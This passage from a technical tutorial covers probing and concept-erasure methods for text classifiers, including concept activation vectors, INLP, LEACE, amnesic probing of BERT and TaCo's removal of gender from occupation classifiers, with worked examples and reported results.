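where D(v) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Different articles activate different units, so the directions without effect differ too.

Suppose a score equals ReLU(v₁ + v₃), where v₃ is 1 if the text mentions a company and −1 if it doesn't. If v₁ is −3, the score is 0 either way. If v₁ is 1, the score is 2 with a company mention and 0 without one. Whether the head uses the property therefore depends on the text's value of v₁.

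With BERT's tanh, the entries of D(v) are slopes that change continuously with v. A direction that has no effect on the scores at one point can affect them after a small step.

Even an exact result for a linear head doesn't show how earlier layers use information. In text 1 above, the extractor may have set v₁ to 1 because the text named a company, and v₃ may be a leftover copy of the same information. Editing v₃ would then not change the label, but deleting the company's name from the text could.

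### Properties that training made useless

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether networks also encode properties that can't help with their task. The task was MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. For each property, they built a training set in which that property was constant. In the set for tense, for example, both sentences in all 69,652 pairs had a past-tense main verb, so tense couldn't help distinguish the classes.

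They compared networks trained on these sets with networks trained on equally large random samples of MultiNLI. They then used a probe with 200 hidden units to predict the property. The table gives probe accuracy in percent for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, and guessing would give 50%:

| Property | Random sample | Property held constant | Random sample, untrained word vectors | Property held constant, untrained word vectors |
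|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.93 | 82.79 | 63.75 | 63.07 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 | 68.50 | 69.12 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 | 63.89 | 63.77 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors, since accuracy fell by about 10 to 20 points when the networks started with random ones. But even with random vectors, accuracy stayed well above chance and the two training sets gave similar results.

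The sets were not perfectly constant, because an automatic parser assigned the labels. These labels matched the standard probing labels for only 88% to 89% of sentences. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings start with the same letter, "a" or "b", and inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe detected it with accuracy well above chance. The probe's accuracy fell when they made the network's vectors smaller, while accuracy on the main task stayed about the same. Networks with spare capacity may therefore keep irrelevant information because nothing forces them to discard it.

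None of these networks was a transformer. The experiments also show that a property was useless during training, which doesn't quite show that the trained network doesn't use it. A classifier trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond to the present tense in some arbitrary way.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to connect a probe with the classifier's output. The interpretability library Captum includes the method. The user collects examples of a concept and a set of other examples, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish their vectors. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets. For logistic regression, this is the probe's weight vector m. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is

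S_k(v) = ∇z_k(v) · m

The gradient ∇z_k(v) gives the rate at which the class score changes with each entry of v. If S_k is positive, a small step along m raises the score. The method calculates this sensitivity for many texts of one class and reports either the share of texts for which it is positive or a summary of the magnitudes.

With a linear head, the gradient is row k of W for every text, so the share is always 0% or 100% and only the magnitude is informative. In the three-number example, the direction for company mentions, (0, 0, 1), has a sensitivity of zero for both classes. The direction for length, (0, 1, 0), has a sensitivity of 1 for both, although length doesn't affect the probabilities. Subtracting one class's sensitivity from the other's gives the correct answer, zero.

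The concept vector also has the probe's weaknesses. If company mentions were more common in class A, a probe might learn m = (0.5, 0, 1). The sensitivity of class A would then be 0.5, all of it from the number that separates the classes.

The result also depends on the scale of the vector's entries. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) points out that an invertible linear map can preserve all information and all linear scores but change the angles between directions. For example, if a class score is v₁ + v₂ and the probe's direction is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 2 − 1 = 1. Doubling the first entry of every vector and halving the corresponding weights in the head and the probe leaves the predictions of both unchanged, but the sensitivity becomes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Using the difference between the mean vectors of texts with and without the concept avoids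 this problem, because that difference scales with the vectors, but it doesn't remove the effect of correlated properties.

Captum's tutorial checks for chance results by repeating the procedure with five sets of random text and applying a significance test. It tests the concept "positive adjectives" on a convolutional network that classifies film reviews. The concept scored consistently high for three positive sentences and lower than the random text for three negative ones. The significance test helps rule out directions that reflect only noise, but a direction that reflects a correlated property would still pass.

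### Erasing a property with INLP and LEACE

Concept erasure changes the vectors so that probes can no longer predict a property. If the head then gives different answers, the erased information may have mattered. Ravfogel and colleagues published a widely used method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in 2020. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, describe its steps:

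1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the probe's directions from every vector. For a single direction w of length 1, this means replacing v with v − (w · v)w.
3. Train a new probe on the results and repeat, until accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common value.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one step. For a yes-or-no property, let δ be the difference between the two groups' mean vectors, μ the overall mean, Σ the covariance matrix of all the vectors, and m = Σ⁻¹δ. The new vector is

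v′ = v − δ × (m · (v − μ)) / (m · δ)

An example with four texts shows the difference:

| Text | Has the property | Original vector | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | Yes | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | No | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 4 | No | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (0, −2) |

The linear probe with the widest margin between the groups uses only the first number, so INLP removes that number. The second number still contains some information, since the rule "above 2 means yes" is right for three of the four texts. A second round of INLP removes this number too and leaves four identical vectors. LEACE instead subtracts the first number from both entries, which gives the two groups the same vectors but lets the second number still vary.

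INLP needed two rounds here, although the group means differ in only one direction. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* therefore warns against treating the number of rounds as the number of dimensions a concept occupies.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) summarizes LEACE's guarantee that, after erasure, no linear predictor does better than the best constant predictor under a convex loss. This holds because LEACE makes the group means equal. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean vector. The predictor gives the same output at both means, so a constant predictor with that output does at least as well. LEACE achieves this while changing the vectors as little as possible in average squared distance.

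The guarantee covers logistic loss but not accuracy. Suppose one entry of the erased vectors is 3, −1, −1 and −1 for four texts with the property, and −3, 1, 1 and 1 for four without it. Both means are zero, so logistic regression can't achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction. But a rule that predicts the property when the entry is negative is right for six of the eight texts.

Non-linear probes can recover even more. If the entry is 2 or −2 equally often for texts with the property and always 0 for the others, the means are equal, but the entry's absolute value identifies the property perfectly. DistilBERT's head is also non-linear in v, so erasing a property from v with LEACE doesn't guarantee that the head can't use it. The guarantee applies much more closely at u, where only a linear layer remains.

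### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to test which properties BERT uses when it predicts words. They removed a property from the last layer's hidden states, passed the edited vectors to the word-prediction layer and measured its accuracy.

They also ran two controls. Because removing any part of a vector can do damage, they removed an equal number of random directions. To check whether INLP had removed other information too, they added the correct value of the property back as a learned vector of 32 numbers and retrained the word-prediction layer. In the results below, the model could see the words it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%:

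| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy, random removal (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) | Word accuracy, property given back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.00 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 |
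| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But removing this information didn't reduce word-prediction accuracy. Removing information about the broad part of speech reduced it by 32 points, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 5. This is good evidence that the word-prediction layer relies on something closely related to the part of speech.

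The evidence on grammatical dependencies is much weaker. Elazar and colleagues list them as important because removing them lowered word accuracy by 87 points, but removing random directions lowered it by 82. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's pre-training, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%. Removing 738 or more of the vector's 768 directions leaves too little of it to test anything.

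The average can also obscure large differences between words. With the words hidden, removing the broad part of speech lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Similarly, a property could matter for one class in a topic classifier and not for the others.

Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from earlier layers and found that later layers partly restored them. After they removed the broad part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. The later layers could have rebuilt the property from non-linear traces. Some of it may also have returned through [CLS] and the separator token, whose hidden states the researchers left unchanged. Because they didn't erase anything from [CLS], the study doesn't directly test its vector.

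### Removing gender from occupation classifiers with TaCo

*TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) provides a more direct test. It uses the *Bios* dataset, about 440,000 short biographies labelled with one of 28 occupations and the person's gender, recorded as male or female. The paper fine-tuned RoBERTa, DistilBERT, DeBERTa and T5 to predict the occupation, then tried to remove gender from the pooled vectors.

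TaCo factorizes the activation matrix into 20 concepts, for example with SVD. It trains a small neural network to predict gender from the vectors, then uses Sobol indices to estimate each concept's importance for gender and for occupation. It deletes the concepts with the highest ratio of gender importance to occupation importance, rebuilds the vectors and trains a new occupation head on them.

Jourdan gives the accuracy for RoBERTa in the later thesis. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units made both predictions:

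| Input | Gender accuracy (%) | Occupation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 96 | 86.4 |
| Vectors with one concept removed | 82.3 | 86.3 |
| Vectors with four concepts removed | 79.4 | 86.3 |
| Vectors from a model trained without explicit gender words | 79.8 | 86 |
| The occupation label alone | 62 | Not applicable |

To train the model in the fourth row, the researchers replaced first names with "Sam" and neutralized words such as "he" and "she". Removing four concepts gave about the same result without retraining the extractor. Removing more concepts lowered gender accuracy further, while occupation accuracy stayed about the same until the fourteenth concept.

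The deleted concepts were partly recognizable. The top-ranked one had an importance of 32% for gender and 5% for occupation, and its main words included "she" and "his". Another had similar importance for both (16% and 12%) and appeared in biographies from occupations with an uneven gender balance, such as dietitians, 92.8% of whom were women. Deleting that concept removes information about occupation as well as gender. Factorization with PCA, which is SVD on centred data, erased gender slightly better when the probes were non-linear, but its concepts were hard to interpret.

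### Destroyed or only partly removed

After TaCo deletes four concepts, a small neural network still predicts gender with 79.4% accuracy, 17 points above the 62% possible from occupation alone. A stronger probe might do better. Jourdan and colleagues claim that TaCo destroys information instead of merely hiding it from linear models, so no model can recover it. This is true of anything contained only in the deleted concepts, but some information about gender remains in the concepts that are kept.

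Like TaCo, the older methods INLP and LEACE permanently remove directions, so the distinction between destroying and hiding information doesn't separate TaCo from them. Non-linear probes succeed because of the information that remains, and it is more useful to compare the methods by how much these probes can still recover. In the TaCo experiments, LEACE and a related method, RLACE, hid gender well from logistic regression but not from a neural network. TaCo further reduced the neural network's accuracy at predicting gender, with little loss in occupation accuracy.

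More recent work aims directly at non-linear probes. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measure how strongly the vectors and the property depend on each other with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which they estimate as

(1/n²) trace(KHLH)

K contains the similarity of every pair of vectors, L contains the similarity of their property values, and H subtracts the averages. The measure is high if texts with similar vectors also tend to share the property. With suitable similarity functions, its true value is zero only if the vectors and the property are independent. The Obliviator method repeatedly trains small networks to reduce this dependence while keeping the vectors informative about the task.

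Obliviator was tested on CLS vectors from BERT, including vectors from a BERT model fine-tuned to predict occupation from biographies. The reported scores come from the best of several non-linear probes used to recover the removed attribute. On the fine-tuned biography vectors, the best earlier method compared left gender accuracy 14 points above the majority baseline, while Obliviator brought it close to that baseline. The comparison included INLP but not TaCo or LEACE. On two sets of tweets, where the attribute to remove was the writer's race, the best earlier methods left accuracy 12 and 13 points above the baseline.

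*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also reports strong erasure on the biographies. Three kinds of non-linear probe predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 53.7%. Occupation accuracy on the same vectors was 73.3% to 75.4%. The models and probes differ from those in the TaCo experiments, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Some loss of occupation accuracy is unavoidable at this level of erasure. Occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy, so a vector that holds gender accuracy below that level cannot identify everyone's occupation perfectly. Akbari and colleagues found only a mild loss with vectors from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model when their method used the occupation labels. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link. A better model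 can reduce the loss, but the correlation between occupation and gender in the labels still rules out combining perfect occupation accuracy with complete erasure.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* checks erased vectors with separate linear probes within each task class, on balanced data, and with a non-linear probe. It claims better task accuracy at the same level of linear leakage, not complete removal.

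### When the output changes but the information remains

Erasure experiments test whether the output changes after a property is removed from the vector. But a property can also remain in the vector after the output stops reflecting it, so the output alone can't show that the property is gone. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) studies "unlearning" methods, which make an image classifier stop recognizing one class without retraining it from scratch. After several of these methods, a ResNet-18's output suggested that it had forgotten the class, but a linear probe could still recover the class from its vectors. The best method reduced probe accuracy on the forgotten class to 46.0%, close to the result for a network retrained without that class.

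### Side effects of erasure

Erasure can make a classifier appear to use a property that it ignores. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts in two equal classes, 80% of class A and 20% of class B have a property. If v is a single number, 1 for class A and −1 for class B, it averages 0.6 for texts with the property and −0.6 for texts without it, so LEACE removes it. The head's accuracy then falls from 100% to 50%, although v contained only the class.

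The control that gives the property back would reveal the problem, because accuracy would recover to only 80%, so the erasure must have removed something else. Another solution is to erase the property separately within each predicted class. All vectors within a class are identical here, so there would be nothing to erase and the output wouldn't change.

The edited vectors may also be unlike any that the head received in training. DistilBERT's v has passed through a normalization step, and a projection generally breaks the pattern that this step creates. INLP's projection can also shift every vector by a large amount. Suppose the entry along one direction is 6 for articles that mention a company and 4 for the others, and the head gives this direction a weight of 0.5 for Business. Setting the entry to zero, as INLP does, lowers the Business score by 3 points for the first group and 2 for the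 second, although the property accounts for a difference of only one point between them. Setting it to the average, 5, changes each score by half a point and preserves the overall mean, as LEACE does.

Random directions are only a partial control for this damage. The vectors may vary much less along a typical random direction in 768 dimensions than along the direction a probe finds, so removing the random direction moves them less. A fairer control would move them the same distance in random directions. The number of dimensions removed also matters. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as its method, LEOPARD, keeps fewer dimensions. Heavy erasure can therefore remove a lot of other information along with the property.

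TaCo retrains the occupation head after removing four concepts, and the new head performs almost as well, so a head can predict occupation without them. But the original head may have relied on those concepts, and the new one may use other evidence instead. Testing whether the original classifier used them requires passing the edited vectors through its own unchanged head.

Accuracy can still fail to show the effect of an edit. If the edit corrects the predicted occupation for 20 of 1,000 biographies and makes it wrong for another 20, accuracy stays the same although 40 labels changed. Those changes could all affect women in one occupation. A researcher should compare the scores and labels before and after the edit for each text, and separately for each gender and occupation.

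To run such a test for company mentions in the AG News classifier, one would erase the property from u within each predicted class, replace it with the class average and apply the original last layer. If the scores change much more than they do after equally large random edits, the head probably uses company mentions or something closely correlated with them. If they don't, the extractor may still have used the mentions in an earlier layer. One could test for that by replacing the company names in the articles with neutral words and running the whole classifier again.
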